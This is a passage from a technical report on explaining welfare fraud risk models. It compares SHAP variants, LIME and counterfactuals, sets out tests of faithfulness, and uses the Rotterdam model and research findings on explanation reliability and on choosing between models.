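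### Four versions of SHAP on the toy model

SHAP values can also disagree with one another, even when every calculation is exact. The toy model shows where the difference arises, again for the person with both a missed appointment (A) and a recent move (B), whose score is 0.90. With only two variables, the SHAP formula reduces to an average over two orders:

φ_A = ½ [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B)]

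φ_B = ½ [v(B) − v(none)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(A)]

All versions of SHAP start from the average score, v(none) = 0.44, and end at v(A and B) = 0.90. They differ only in v(A) and v(B), the expected scores when only one fact is given and the method has to fill in the other.

Interventional SHAP fills in the unknown fact from all 100 people, which gives v(A) = 0.60 and v(B) = 0.50, as calculated earlier.

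Conditional SHAP uses only people who share the known fact. Of the 50 people who missed an appointment, 40 also moved and 10 did not, so v(A) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. Of the 50 people who moved, 40 had also missed an appointment, so v(B) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Both figures are higher than the interventional ones because each fact makes the other more likely.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP follows both branches at a question about an unknown fact, weighted by the training cases in each. Suppose the tree asks about A first, and the 100 people are also the training cases:

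- If only A is known, the method follows the branch for a missed appointment and reaches the question about B. Of the 50 cases there, 40 went to the leaf worth 0.9 and 10 to the leaf worth 0.3, so v(A) = 0.78.
- If only B is known, the method cannot answer the first question and follows both branches with equal weight. One leads straight to the leaf worth 0.1. The other leads to the question about B, which the method can answer, and then to the leaf worth 0.9. This gives v(B) = 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.50.

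Now rewrite the tree so that it asks about B first and then about A on both branches. Everybody's score stays the same:

- If only A is known, half the weight goes to people who did not move, where a missed appointment leads to 0.3. The other half goes to people who moved, where it leads to 0.9. This gives v(A) = 0.15 + 0.45 = 0.60.
- If only B is known, the method follows the branch for people who moved. Of the 50 cases there, 40 had missed an appointment and 10 had not, so v(B) = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74.

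The table puts these values into the formula.

| Version of SHAP | v(A) | v(B) | Attribution to A | Attribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.60 | 0.50 | (0.16 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.28 | (0.06 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.18 |
| Conditional | 0.78 | 0.74 | (0.34 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.25 | (0.30 + 0.12) / 2 = 0.21 |
| Path-dependent, A first | 0.78 | 0.50 | (0.34 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.37 | (0.06 + 0.12) / 2 = 0.09 |
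| Path-dependent, B first | 0.60 | 0.74 | (0.16 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.16 | (0.30 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.30 |

When A is at the top of the tree, the path-dependent version takes v(A) from the conditional calculation and v(B) from the interventional one. When B is at the top, it takes v(B) from the conditional calculation and v(A) from the interventional one. Only the value for the top variable therefore reflects the link between the two. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) traces the problem to a hidden assumption that the variables in a tree's questions are independent of the remaining ones. If missing an appointment and moving were unrelated in the toy population, all four versions would agree.

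Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, prove that path-dependent values need not approach the interventional ones, no matter how large the dataset is. They also compared the path-dependent calculation with their own method, FastPD, on XGBoost models for 96 datasets. FastPD uses every background record. On 33 of the datasets, the importance of leading variables or combinations of variables differed by more than 30 percent between the two methods.

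In one case, the choice of method changed what an auditor would conclude about men and women. For a model that predicts income from American census data, FastPD estimates showed that, beyond age's general effect, being of prime working age slightly raised the prediction for husbands but left it unchanged or slightly lowered it for wives. The path-dependent calculation showed no such difference.

The interventional and conditional versions also differ because they measure different things. Interventional SHAP measures how the model uses a fact. Conditional SHAP also includes what can be inferred from that fact about the rest of the file, so it can give credit to a variable that the model never uses. Suppose a simpler model gave 0.8 to people with a missed appointment and 0.2 to everyone else, whether or not they had moved. For someone who had moved and missed an appointment, interventional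 SHAP would attribute zero to the move, but conditional SHAP would attribute 0.09 because most people who moved had also missed an appointment.

*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* calls interventional values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data". A letter that blamed the move would misdescribe the simpler model. But a conditional value could help an auditor check whether a model that doesn't use nationality as an input still tracks it through other variables.

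### Background data, encoding and noise

Two runs of the same method can also disagree. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refused loan applicant. In one run, the three main reasons were the loan amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another, they were savings, the current account and credit history. The model and the applicant were the same, but the software had drawn different background records.

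That model was a neural network, but Hwang and colleagues also tested random forests and XGBoost. They ran sampled versions of SHAP five times with 100 background records each. The top-ranked variables changed substantially between runs, across datasets and types of model, even for predictions the model made with high confidence. These reversals could occur even when the attributions barely changed. If two variables have attributions of 0.101 and 0.099, a tiny change could swap the first and second reasons in a letter.

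For a tree ensemble, an agency can avoid most of this noise by using interventional TreeSHAP with every available record as background data. The analyst should check that the software uses all of them, because Liu and colleagues report that the shap package used at most 100. In their comparison, reducing FastPD's background data to 100 records caused differences of more than 30 percent on nine of the 96 datasets, and reducing it to 50 did so on 18. When the full dataset is too large to use, they suggest checking whether 100 records give about the same result as 200.

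Some analysts instead summarise the background data with k-means, which replaces groups of similar records with their averages. Hwang and colleagues found that this made repeated runs more consistent, but that the results could differ sharply from those based on the full data. An average of several people's records may not describe a possible person. If the software stores occupations as code numbers, for example, the average can be a fraction that matches no occupation. Repeated runs can then agree closely even though they compare the recipient with people who do not exist.

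The way data are encoded for a model can also change an explanation. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest of 200 trees on the same kind of census data and then kept it fixed. Patel replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band before passing it to the forest, using three, five or ten bands of either equal width or roughly equal numbers of people. With three bands of equal width, the forest received an age of 29 for everyone under about 41.

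Patel explained the scores of 120 people in each of these six set-ups, using both KernelSHAP and LIME. Patel also reran both methods on the exact ages with new random draws to measure how much the attributions changed through noise alone. KernelSHAP's attribution to age changed more than it did through noise in all six set-ups, typically 2.4 to 59 times as much. LIME's attribution to age did so in only two, both with three age bands. LIME was about five times as noisy as KernelSHAP on a common scale, so anyone comparing a single pair of LIME runs could easily have seen an effect of banding where there was none.

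The age bands changed the predicted outcome for at most 5.8 percent of people and hardly affected the order of the variables. The median rank correlation with the original order was never below 0.979, and the top three variables usually stayed the same. A letter that listed three reasons would usually have given the same ones without the bands, but a letter that gave a figure for age could have changed noticeably. Hwang and colleagues found the opposite, with modest changes in size and large changes in rank, so an analyst should check both size and rank.

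KernelSHAP's response was not an error. Patel shows that using age bands in this way is exactly equivalent to giving the forest banded ages for both the person and the background records. The method was explaining a different input. An agency should therefore explain the data in the form the model actually receives. LIME's software can break this rule by default, because it divides numerical variables into four bands even if the model uses exact values. In Patel's study, this setting raised LIME's median local fit (R²) from about 0.55 to 0.62. The formula fitted better, but it described age bands that the model did not use. (This was one dataset and one banded variable, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.)

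The table separates the sources of disagreement by what an analyst can do about them.

| Source | Example | Does more computation help? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions | Interventional or conditional SHAP | No | State the question and use the version that answers it |
| Different comparison groups | All recipients, or only those without irregularities | No | Choose a group and justify it |
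| Different encoding or settings | Exact age or age bands | No | Match the model's own inputs and record the settings |
| Random sampling | Two draws of 100 background records | Yes | Use more records, or all of them |
| Arrangement of the tree | Path-dependent SHAP with A or B first | No | Use another version |

Patel's control takes little computation and helps identify noise. If two methods differ no more than two runs of the same method do, the difference may be noise. If the difference remains when the analyst uses many more samples, it comes from one of the other sources.

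### Averaging, voting and choosing the question

Averaging is a good way to reduce noise. An interventional SHAP value is already an average over background records, so averaging five exact TreeSHAP runs with 100 different records each gives the same result as one run with all 500.

Averaging different methods makes much less sense. Pratama and Tseng put SHAP and LIME scores on a common scale and averaged them, hoping to cancel out each method's peculiarities. After seeing how much the two methods' rankings differed, they concluded that an averaged ranking is "not the consensus of anything". In the toy model, the average of the interventional and conditional values is 0.265 for the appointment and 0.195 for the move, but these averages are not answers to either of the two questions.

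A majority vote has a similar weakness. Suppose an agency gives as the main reason whichever variable most versions of SHAP rank first. In the toy model, the interventional, conditional and path-dependent versions all rank the appointment first if the tree splits on the appointment before the move. If the tree splits on the move first, only two of the three do. The strength of the consensus therefore depends on the order of the splits, which doesn't affect anyone's score.

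Pratama and Tseng suggest reporting the variables that both methods select, without ranking them. For the person in the toy model, this would give "a missed appointment and a recent move", which is also the sufficient reason for the review. On their credit model, however, this would leave out home ownership, which LIME ranked first. Agreement between methods does not prove that an explanation is true of the model, and a variable that only one method selects may still be important.

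Grouping related variables is more promising. In the toy model, all four versions of SHAP give the appointment and the move a combined 0.46, because they differ only in how they divide it. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* discusses grouping as a way to reduce the difference between interventional and conditional values. In a larger model, the versions may still differ if variables in separate groups are related. Grouping also makes the explanation less specific, so a recipient told only about "appointments and address" would not know which record to check. But a single figure for Rotterdam's twenty or so language measures would probably make it easier to object.

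Another option is to show the disagreement instead of resolving it. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that displays TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME attributions for a random forest alongside rules extracted from its trees. Users look for contradictions and compare them with what they know about the subject. Three specialists found it useful for avoiding excessive trust in predictions, but the one without a background in explanation methods had more difficulty connecting the rules to the attributions. This approach suits people who build or audit a model better than it suits a busy caseworker, and it suits a recipient reading a decision letter even less.

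The most defensible remedy is to choose the method that fits the question. The GDPR requires a description of how the model used a recipient's data in an automated decision. Interventional SHAP, with ordinary recipients as background, suits this better than conditional SHAP because it gives no credit to variables the model ignores. A recipient who asks what would have prevented the review needs a counterfactual. An auditor looking for variables that stand in for nationality may want conditional SHAP values. Path-dependent SHAP seems unlikely to answer any question a recipient or auditor would ask, because its values can change when the model's behaviour does not.

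Choosing a method to fit the question still leaves the agency some discretion. For the same person in the toy model, it could attribute anything from 0.09 to 0.30 to the move, and pick the figure easiest to defend. To prevent this, the agency should fix the question, method, background data and encoding before it sees any results, and use them for every recipient.

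## Testing an explanation against what the model does

Fixing the method in advance stops an agency from picking the most convenient explanation, but the explanation can still be false, even when several methods agree. For example, ten people in the toy population moved recently and missed no appointment. For each of them, all four versions of SHAP give the move a positive attribution, of 0.03 or 0.15 depending on the version. But deleting the move from the person's record and rerunning the model leaves the score at exactly 0.1.

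The calculation is correct. In the interventional version, revealing the move first raises the expected score from 0.44 to 0.50, because the appointment record is still unknown and might be a bad one. Revealing the move second, after the appointment record, changes nothing, so the move's contribution is the average of 0.06 and 0, or 0.03. But a letter that said "your recent move raised your score" would mislead this person.

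*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) relies on Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if it seems reasonable to a human reader, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its result. In legal settings, according to the study, an unfaithful explanation can look like principled reasoning while concealing biased or arbitrary patterns. Readers can judge whether an explanation is plausible by reading it, but checking whether it is faithful usually requires running the model.

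### Four tests

The most direct test is to change the facts that the explanation names, rescore the record, and compare the result with what the explanation implies. A counterfactual implies that the decision will reverse, while a sufficient reason implies that it will stay the same whatever else changes. A LIME coefficient implies that the score will fall by roughly that amount. A SHAP value implies no particular score for an altered record, so for SHAP the test can reveal misleading wording but not faulty arithmetic.

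Changing one fact at a time can miss facts that matter if any one of them is enough to produce the same score. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to anyone who missed an appointment or ignored a letter, and 0.1 to everyone else. For a person who did both, removing either fact leaves the score at 0.9, so an analyst who tested them separately would conclude that neither mattered. Removing both lowers the score to 0.1.

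A deletion test checks the order of the reasons. The analyst deletes the facts one by one, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records how far the score has fallen after each step. "Deleting" a fact usually means replacing it with values from background data and averaging the scores. For the person in the toy model with both a missed appointment and a recent move, the results are:

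| Deleted first | Score after one deletion | Score after two | Average fall from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed appointment | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Recent move | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

A good ranking makes the score fall early, so the appointment belongs first. Path-dependent SHAP ranks the move first when the tree happens to ask about the move first, and it fails this test. (Researchers call the average fall the area over the perturbation curve. A related measure, sufficiency, keeps only the top-ranked facts and checks how close the score stays to the original.)

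The test measures the order of the attributions, not their size, so shares of 0.28 and 0.18 get the same result as 0.37 and 0.09. It also favours methods that fill in missing facts the way the test does, which gives interventional SHAP an advantage that is not entirely due to better explanations.

An analyst can also test the explanation software on a model whose rule is already known. Additive models, in which each variable contributes separately, are convenient for this. As Günther and colleagues note, the interventional SHAP value in such a model is the variable's contribution for a given person minus its average contribution. Suppose a model adds 0.3 for a missed appointment and 0.1 for a move, and half the background population has each. A person with both should get SHAP values of 0.15 and 0.05. If the software returns anything else, it has a fault or is computing something different.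 Correct values are weaker evidence that it will work on the agency's real model, which probably contains interactions that the additive model lacks.

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared SHAP and LIME explanations with known true effects and found that the explanations did not reliably recover the direction or relative strength of those effects, even when the model predicted accurately. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a fraud model to learn what causes fraud. It does not prove that the explanations misrepresent the model, because the model itself may have learned something other than the true rule behind the data.

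The last test repeats the explanation with new random seeds and new background data. Hwang and colleagues use one seed for training the model and another for the explanation software. Varying only the explanation seed shows how much noise the explanation method adds, and varying the training seed shows how much the reasons depend on randomness in training. To judge whether the disagreement between runs is large, they compare it with the disagreement among randomly generated attributions and rankings. A method can still return the same misleading answer every time. Path-dependent SHAP, for example, has no random component, so it passes a repeat test perfectly even when its answer is misleading.

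| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Change the named facts and rescore | A named fact with no effect on this person's score, or with the opposite effect | Facts that stand in for each other; effects that appear only in impossible records |
| Delete facts in order | A wrong ranking | Wrong sizes; bias from the way the test fills in deleted facts |
| Explain a model with a known rule | Software faults and general weaknesses of a method | Errors that arise only in the agency's own model |
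| Repeat with new seeds and background data | Noise, and dependence on the comparison group | An error that every run repeats |

An agency that sends individual letters needs the first test most, because it is the only one of the four that checks a statement about one person's record. *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026), a study of financial fraud detection, advises institutions to supplement SHAP with permutation importance and with ablation, which removes something from the model and measures how much worse it performs. Those are sensible checks on the model as a whole, but they don't show whether the reasons given to one recipient are correct. Providers can also manipulate explanations, so an outside checker should run the model rather than rely on the provider's test results.

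### Changing one trait for all of Rotterdam

The journalists at Lighthouse Reports had the Rotterdam model file and its training data, so they could apply the first test to thousands of people at once. To test gender, they made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and left the rest of each record unchanged. They then scored both copies and compared the average scores and the share of people above the high-risk threshold, which they set at the top 10 percent of scores in the training data.

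They also compared the real groups, such as the actual men and women in the data. The two comparisons often gave different answers.

| Trait | Comparing real groups | Changing only the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher | Average score almost 0.02 higher |
| Being a parent | Over-represented among high scores by a factor of almost 1.7 | Over-represented by a factor of 1.09 with one child |
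| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to be flagged | More than 1.5 times as likely as someone who passed 720 days ago |

Parents scored high mostly because of things that go with being a parent, such as having been in a relationship, and only partly because of parenthood itself. A letter that gave parenthood as a main reason because parents scored higher as a group would have greatly exaggerated its effect. Comparing women's scores with men's would have understated the effect of gender, because women in the data had other characteristics that lowered their scores.

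The tests also show the combined effect of the language variables, which the city's own importance ranking left out because it listed the 20 or so variables one at a time. When the journalists changed the variables for Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were about 2.22 times as likely to be flagged as the same people with strong Dutch. The ranking put age far ahead of the other variables, and age did affect the scores. When the journalists changed only age, the average score ranged from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher.

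This shows that a ranking can be correct about each variable on its own and still fail to show a large effect. It does not show that language counted for more than age. The two figures are not comparable, because the one for age is a change in the average score and the one for language is a ratio between the shares of people flagged. The city later concluded that the Dutch language variables were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background.

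*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a theoretical counterpart to this result. Attributions to single features cannot represent even some very simple models with one group of correlated features, but attributions to whole groups can. This strengthens the case for giving Rotterdam's language variables a single combined figure.

Rescoring correctly shows that the model gave young people higher scores, but the training data included only 52 people under 27. "Your age raised your score" could therefore be a faithful explanation even though the pattern is poorly supported. The journalists did not have the fraud labels, so they could not check whether young people, or any other group, really had more irregularities. A recipient may have good grounds to object to a reason that passes every test in the table above, because faithfulness only means that the reason matches what the model does.

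Much of the journalists' work went into avoiding impossible combinations of traits. They found more than 130 dependencies between variables. For example, someone recorded as a parent must have at least one child, so they changed both variables together. They treated the nine yes-or-no columns for district of residence as one trait. Some odd combinations still got through, such as a person over 60 with a young child. They also repeated the experiments on artificial records that imitated the training data, with mostly similar results. In the artificial data, the comparison between men and women reversed, with men slightly more likely to be flagged, but changing gender alone still gave women higher scores. This is to be expected if rescoring measures only the model, while the group comparison also reflects who is in the data.

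The journalists used exact values of 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 days at an address rather than ranges such as 11 to 100 days, because a tree can have a cut-off in the middle of a range. But with these values they would miss an effect that applies only to people with 400 to 600 days.

Averages over everyone can also hide differences between individuals. Being a woman added 0.018 to the average score for people with children and 0.022 for people without. Combinations of traits mattered far more than single traits. When the journalists changed every record to describe a migrant mother, the records were more than five times as likely to be flagged as when they changed every record to describe a single Dutch man. To check a reason given in one recipient's letter, the city would have to rescore that recipient's own record, which takes a fraction of a second.

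### What a reader can infer from the explanation alone

Recipients don't have the model, so they can't rescore anything. They have a score, an explanation and perhaps some general knowledge of how the model works. In a version of their paper dated 30 November 2026, Günther and colleagues ask whether recipients can learn anything about the model's other predictions from the explanation that they couldn't learn from the score alone.

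Their definition starts with the set of all models the reader considers possible. Call F_predict the models in that set that give this person the score they received, and F_explain the models that give both that score and the same explanation. Now draw a random sample S of other people. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough sample,

Pr( F_explain on S is strictly smaller than F_predict on S ) > 0

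where "F on S" means all the combinations of scores that the models in F could give to the people in S. In other words, the explanation has to rule out at least one combination that was possible before. This is a low bar. An "explanation" that merely repeated the score would fail it, though nobody could call it false.

Interventional SHAP also fails if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, because one person's SHAP values do not rule out any combination of scores for a sample of other people. Those SHAP values depend only on the average score and on the scores of records that share at least one feature value with that person, such as exactly the same age. A deep enough tree can put each person in the sample in a leaf so small that no record inside it shares a feature value with the first person. These leaves can hold any scores while the rest of the tree keeps the SHAP values unchanged.

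This argument fails when the tree's depth is limited. A tree with at most K questions on any path has at most 2^K leaves, so it can give at most 2^K different scores. Once the sample uses all the leaves, none are left for adjusting the SHAP values. The SHAP explanation then rules out some combinations of scores, which makes it informative.

The other methods follow a similar pattern. For trees of unlimited depth, the results are:

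| Explanation | Informative? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | No | Tiny leaves can give other people any scores |
| Anchor with precision below 100 percent | No | The exceptions could be anywhere within the rule |
| Anchor with precision of 100 percent | Yes | Everyone who fits the rule gets the same decision |
| A counterfactual that need not be the nearest | No | It reveals the decision for a single record |
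| The nearest counterfactual | Yes | Every closer record must get the original decision |

SHAP explanations, ordinary counterfactuals and imperfect anchors become informative if the reader knows a limit on the depth of the trees. Günther and colleagues prove that without such a limit, any finite number of SHAP explanations or ordinary counterfactuals remains uninformative, as does any finite number of imperfect anchors that do not overlap. Recipients would therefore be no better off in this respect if they pooled their letters.

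For tree ensembles, the integer and constraint programming methods described earlier prove that a counterfactual is the nearest one. Günther and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about these models when they remark that counterfactuals in practice come from search heuristics and so aren't guaranteed to be the nearest. An agency that uses the exact methods can state that "no smaller change to your record would have altered the decision", which is informative. If the search excluded implausible records or held age fixed, the statement covers only the changes that the search allowed. A sufficient reason written with ranges instead of exact values is also informative, because it works like an anchor with 100 percent precision.

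These results do not settle the case of an ensemble like Rotterdam's, which has 500 trees of up to nine questions each. The negative result does not apply because it needs trees that can grow without limit, and the positive result does not apply directly because it covers only single trees. The ensemble can be rewritten as a single tree that asks all its questions in turn, but that tree could be 4,500 questions deep. The proof would then require a sample of about 2^4500 people, a number with 1,355 digits. Even that sample might not be enough, because a guarantee for all trees of that depth does not automatically hold for the smaller set of trees that come from ensembles.

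The theorems also assume that the data vary continuously, so two people almost never share an exact value. Many of Rotterdam's variables were yes-or-no facts, which thousands of people share. SHAP values for one recipient therefore depend on scores that real people receive, and the trick with tiny leaves no longer works in the same way.

An uninformative explanation can still be faithful to the model. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative for additive models built from trees of unlimited depth, even though it recovers each variable's contribution exactly for these models. The explanation can be entirely true of the person who receives it and still reveal nothing about how the model treats other people. Günther and colleagues deny that their results make these explanations wrong or useless, and they consider them reasonable aids for exploring data or finding bugs. They worry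 more about high-risk decisions, where readers want to draw conclusions. They propose supplying extra information about how complex or stable the model is, which an auditor could use but a welfare recipient probably could not.

### Whether attributions show what a change would do

Recipients often care less about how the model treats other people than about what it would do if one fact in their own record changed. Informativeness, as defined above, barely covers this question, because a random sample of continuous data almost never contains a record that matches the recipient's in all but one respect. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) addresses the question directly.

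Even in a model with one variable, a SHAP value doesn't show how the score would change if that variable changed. Suppose a model uses only age, gives a 40-year-old a score of 0.5 and has an average score of 0.4 across the population. The SHAP value for age is 0.1. It would be the same whether the score was rising, falling or flat around the age of 40, as long as the scores of much younger or older people brought the average to 0.4. A 40-year-old who learns that age added 0.1 therefore still doesn't know whether being 42 would have helped.

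The theorem generalises this to every attribution method that is complete and linear. Complete means that the attributions add up to the gap between the score and the average. Linear means that when variables do not interact, each one gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties. Imagine a reader who uses the attribution to decide between two possible behaviours of the model, for example "the score rises with age here" and "the score falls with age here". Let specificity be the reader's guaranteed chance of being right when the first is true, and sensitivity the guaranteed chance when the second is true. Then

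specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always answering "rises" gives 1 and 0. According to the theorem, no way of reading the attribution can guarantee anything better.

The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed in the worst case over a rich set of models. To test whether explanation methods do as badly on ordinary models, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of them tables, and sampled 20 examples per dataset. They changed one variable at a time by up to 10 percent of its range. In almost all the experiments, SHAP was close to random guessing, both at predicting whether increasing a variable would raise the output and at detecting variables that made little difference. LIME and methods based on the slope of the output sometimes did much better on the tables.

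Bilodeau and colleagues did not test tree ensembles. Their theorem as stated doesn't cover them, since it assumes that the set of possible models includes functions made of joined straight lines, and an ensemble's score changes in steps. But the example with age works just as well with steps, so there is little reason to expect boosted trees to avoid the problem. Yes-or-no variables are a clearer exception, because Bilodeau and colleagues say that their results would extend to variables with more than a few distinct values, which leaves out those with only two.

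They recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model many times. They calculate that about 20,000 queries could detect, with over 90 percent sensitivity, whether a model responds to small changes in a group of ten features. The calculation assumes a known limit on how fast the score can change, but a tree ensemble violates that limit at every cut-off.

An analyst can test a tree ensemble exhaustively, one variable at a time, because its score can change only at a cut-off and the model file lists every cut-off. Trying one value between each pair of neighbouring cut-offs is enough. Rotterdam's model contained at most 4,500 questions, so at most 4,500 altered records would show the effect of every possible change to any single variable in one person's file. This takes very little computing and answers the recipient's question exactly. Changes to several variables at once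 have too many combinations to list, so they require the search methods described earlier.

### Irrelevant facts with high SHAP values

The person who moved but missed no appointment also illustrates a more radical criticism of SHAP. The only sufficient reason for the decision not to review this person is that they missed no appointment. Logicians call a fact irrelevant if it appears in no sufficient reason. Because of the link between sufficient reasons and smallest changes, such a fact also appears in no smallest change that would reverse the decision. This person's move is irrelevant in this sense, but its SHAP value is not zero.

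*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) first set out this objection. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) showed that an irrelevant fact can receive the largest SHAP value. One of their examples, restated as a welfare rule, flags people who share a home and have handed in exactly two of three required documents. Someone who shares a home and has handed in all three is not flagged, and would not be flagged whatever their living arrangements, so sharing a home is irrelevant to their result. Yet if every combination of the four facts is equally likely, the SHAP values are −0.12 for each document and +0.17 for sharing a home.

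This happens because SHAP averages over cases in which some documents are unknown. When a document might be missing, sharing a home makes a flag more likely, so SHAP gives sharing a home some credit. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such examples exist for any number of yes-or-no facts from four up.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), by the same two researchers, measured how common the problem is in two published decision trees, one for diagnosing a disease and one for judging whether fruit is ripe. In 151 of 768 records (19.7 percent) for the first tree and 82 of 486 (16.8 percent) for the second, some irrelevant feature had a larger SHAP value, ignoring signs, than some relevant one. The records cover every combination of feature values the trees allow, including ones that few real patients would have, so the share among real cases could be higher or lower. Both models are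 single trees, and the SHAP values were computed for the decision, not for a score.

Huang and Marques-Silva argue that SHAP misleads people about where to look when it gives credit to an irrelevant fact, because such a fact is never needed either to keep the decision or to change it. Defenders of SHAP can reply that attribution and relevance measure different things. SHAP divides up the difference between the model's output and an average output, and nobody promised that it would identify what determines the decision. Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge this reply but don't accept it. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper on database queries by other researchers, takes a similar view. It describes the result as violating a natural requirement that an element which contributes nothing should receive no credit.

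*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) offers a broader defence. It argues that scientific models, like post-hoc explanations, simplify and are strictly speaking false, but still give real understanding if their users know where they are wrong. The paper requires an explanation to yield testable predictions and come with a clear statement of when it holds. This is a reasonable defence of SHAP for an analyst who can run the tests. It is weaker for a recipient, who sees only the finished explanation and cannot tell where it is wrong.

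Both sides are partly right, because they have different readers in mind. Giving the move 0.03 is no problem for a model builder who wants to know what drives scores across the population. But the critics have the better argument about the person who receives the letter, who will take "your move raised your score" as a claim about what happened in their case. An agency can keep using SHAP and avoid that error if, before it names a fact, it rescores the record with that fact changed.

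The critics still use Shapley values. *The Explanation Game* (2025) keeps the averaging over orders but replaces the expected score with 1 if the known facts guarantee the decision and 0 if they do not. In the toy model, for the person who only moved, the absence of a missed appointment then gets 1 and the move gets 0. For the person with both facts, each fact gets 0.5. In tests on several kinds of model, including boosted trees, the rankings from this corrected version had essentially no correlation with those from the standard SHAP software.

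According to *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), no fast exact algorithm for the corrected values exists yet, so the software estimates them by sampling, which brings back some of the noise that TreeSHAP had removed. The corrected values may also add little to a short letter. A person to whom both facts apply learns less from "0.5 each" than from the sufficient reason.

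## Using explanations to choose among candidate models

An agency usually trains several models before it adopts one, and the candidates often do about equally well on past cases. Officials may then look at an explanation of each, such as a ranking of its variables or a few explained cases, and choose the model whose explanation seems most sensible.

Officials have good reason to look beyond test results. In *Bridging the gap*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues describe how the people in the records that public bodies use to train and test models can differ from the people to whom they later apply them. The recorded outcomes may also be biased, and past decisions determine whose outcomes were recorded. Two models can therefore perform equally well on old cases but very differently on new ones. In Rotterdam, the training data contained far too many irregular cases, so a tie on those data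 would have meant little. An explanation can give officials a reason to reject a model that relies on a pattern that will not last, but only if they can recognise such a pattern.

### Can people pick the better model?

The best-known evidence that explanations can help in choosing among models comes from a 2016 experiment by LIME's designers. They trained two classifiers to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The first learned from the original posts and relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. The second learned from posts with many of these misleading words removed. The first classifier was more accurate on the usual test posts, at 94.0 percent against 88.6 percent, but less accurate on a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, at 57.3 percent against 69.0 percent.

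Online workers who were not machine learning experts saw explanations of both classifiers side by side for six posts, with up to six words in each explanation. They then said which classifier would do better in the real world. Most chose correctly, although going by test accuracy would have led them to the wrong one. Workers chose correctly more often with LIME than with a cruder method that removes the most influential words until the prediction changes, and both methods did better when software selected a varied set of posts instead of a random one.

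The experiment shows that an explanation can help people find a defect that test accuracy doesn't reveal. This defect was easy to recognize because "Posting" is plainly not a religious word. An official who reads that a model relies on time at the current address can't be as sure whether that is a defect, because the variable could reflect real irregularities, poverty or the city's past suspicions. The experiment also had no group that was shown meaningless explanations, so it can't show how many people would have chosen correctly for other reasons.

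The same researchers also tested pairs of random forests, which are closer to what an agency would use. Each forest had 30 trees and classified book or DVD reviews. The accuracy of the two forests in a pair differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points on validation data but by at least 5 points on test data, because the researchers had added ten artificial variables that were informative only during training and validation. Simulated users identified the better forest more often with LIME explanations than with the alternatives. However, these simulated users recognised every artificial variable as untrustworthy, which real officials would find difficult.

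In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) added the missing control group. They showed 796 online workers ten pairs of models each. The models predicted Airbnb prices, and each pair had one model trained on listings in New York and one trained on listings in Los Angeles. The correct choice was always the New York model because it was more accurate on new listings in New York, even though the Los Angeles model had done better in validation. Some participants saw SHAP values, some saw the coefficients of a simple linear model, and some saw random numbers presented as an explanation. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

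| Explanation shown | 19 numerical variables | With eight more variables, mostly categories | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5 | 60.2 | 54.8 |
| Ridge regression coefficients | 55.1 | 46.7 | 50.9 |
| Lasso regression coefficients | 54.1 | 54.3 | 54.2 |
| SHAP values | 52.6 | 69.5 | 61.6 |

SHAP helped, but less than the 61.6 percent suggests, because participants with random explanations were right 54.8 percent of the time. Dinu and colleagues think these participants may have chosen whichever model had the smaller error on the listing they saw. That rule gives the right answer for five of the ten listings with the shorter set of variables and six with the longer set, which almost exactly matches their results. Compared with random explanations, SHAP added about 3 percentage points with the shorter set and 9 with the longer one.

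With the shorter set of variables, the two models in each pair differed in accuracy by only about 0.01, so neither was much better than the other. This makes the results for the linear models less surprising. People did best with SHAP and the longer set, where the New York model scored 0.65 and the Los Angeles model 0.29. Candidates that have already tied in an agency's tests may be more like the closely matched pairs.

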